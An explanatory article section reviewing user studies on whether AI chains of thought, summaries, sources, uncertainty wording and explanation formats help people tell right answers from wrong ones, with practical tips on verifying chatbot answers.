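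| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| After-the-fact argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| After-the-fact arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but not for the chain of thought, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. They also say that only the two-sided explanation improved people's judgments of both right and wrong answers, but the summary improved both too, by less. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, differences of less than roughly 14 points could be chance, so the study is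 too small to rank the formats reliably.

They got a clearer result when they asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the chains of thought, even though a different model had written the arguments after R1 had answered. Readers evidently mistook a good justification of the answer for an account of how R1 reached it, which is the confusion between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

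Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine mistakenly took its replies as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step format convinced some of them, and the sources convinced others.

The style of displayed thinking also affects readers. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot whose displayed thinking was emotionally supportive, expert-sounding or absent. How much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it differed between the three versions. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original was too long for participants to read, so the researchers had a model rewrite it in the first person, as if someone were working out the decision in the moment. ChatGPT's summaries have a similar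 style, so some of their appeal may come from the rewriting.

### Which flaws readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of thought about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Most of the chains contained a planted error. When asked whether the reasoning had a factual or logical error, people said yes for 69.0% of chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They said yes for 15.5% of the chains without a planted error.

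Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded reasoning chains and 47.0% of neutral ones, although they said they trusted both equally. People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, only slightly below the 3.23 for chains without errors.

The low rate for missing steps suggests that reading an explanation is an unreliable way to tell whether it is incomplete. An unmentioned influence, such as the remark "I always take it", should be even harder to notice, because the argument can be complete without it.

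Readers do reject reasons that are bad enough. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 people in the UK considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or online for $300. They gave their view on a 100-point scale, read an AI's advice to take the selfish option, and answered again. The advice came with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or none. One absurd reason was that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

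People moved about 7 points towards the advice when it came with no reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Sensible reasons didn't persuade them significantly more than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation because the AI made it, unless the justification contains an obvious warning sign. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that reasons didn't make moral advice more acceptable, whether participants thought it came from a chatbot or a person.

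An adviser's record didn't seem to matter much either. In another experiment, Landes and colleagues had the AI answer ordinary questions well or badly before it gave moral advice. The bad version recommended daily interpretive dance to improve a workplace. People rated it less trustworthy, but its later, sensible advice influenced them just as much. These results show that people don't accept just anything, but few of ChatGPT's mistakes are as obvious as treating a laptop as sentient.

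### What helps readers catch mistakes

Of the features researchers have tested, sources have the best support, probably because they let readers check something outside the reply. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Most people didn't open them, though: 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but people who open sources may just be more careful.

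The links in that study were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support an answer.

Whether to include an explanation alongside the sources depends on how often the model is right. Adding one raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7. If p is the share of answers that are right, the two effects cancel out when

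6.5 × p = 8.7 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 57%. If these effects carry over, people using a model that is right more often than that would make more right decisions with the explanation. They would also catch fewer of its mistakes, which matters more when a mistake could injure someone.

People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they usually still accepted it. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the figures it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory replies and 83.3% of the consistent ones, though other differences between the questions may explain part of that gap.

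Stated uncertainty makes people more cautious. Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" considerably lowered people's confidence in the model's answers. In the cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. Users can't easily get the same benefit from ChatGPT, because the app doesn't show these probabilities. If they ask how sure it is, the model writes a figure, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found such figures less accurate than the underlying probabilities.

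There is less evidence on length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals checked GPT-5's answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had changed the conclusion of some answers without altering the steps before it. The professionals judged an estimated 54% of these altered answers correctly when they were of medium length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. Even the longest answer had only 150 words. There were just seven wrong answers in total, so the differences may be due to the questions rather than the length.

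Structuring an explanation can make it feel easier to check without helping people check it more accurately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), 80 people checked solutions to math problems. Some got solutions divided into linked steps that could each be checked separately. They rated these as more useful than ordinary solutions but judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The structured solutions were also about three times as long. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people saw reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. They preferred plans and lists of subproblems but found errors more easily in a plain chain of thought.

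Users can also ask ChatGPT for the best arguments for and against its answer. The study by Palod and colleagues is too small to prove that this works, but asking takes little effort and may bring up a fact worth checking.

### When to check the explanation and when to check the answer

Lim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people do so only when it takes little effort. An explanation is therefore most useful when the answer is hard to find but each step is easy to confirm. For example, if ChatGPT cites clauses 12 and 31 to explain whether a lease allows a dog, the tenant can check those clauses much faster than they could read the whole lease. Checking the steps of a long calculation is also faster than working them out from scratch.

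For other tasks, testing the answer is quicker. A user can try a spreadsheet formula on a case with a known result, substitute a solution back into its equation, or look up a date. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, and did no better with any of the explanations.

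An explanation saves readers little work when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If ChatGPT answers that a lease has no clause allowing the tenant to leave early, no quotation can prove it, so the tenant has to search the lease to check. Most readers can't judge an explanation of medical advice either, but they can use it to decide what to ask. Someone who reads that ibuprofen is safe at a low dose can ask a pharmacist whether that is still true for people with kidney disease.
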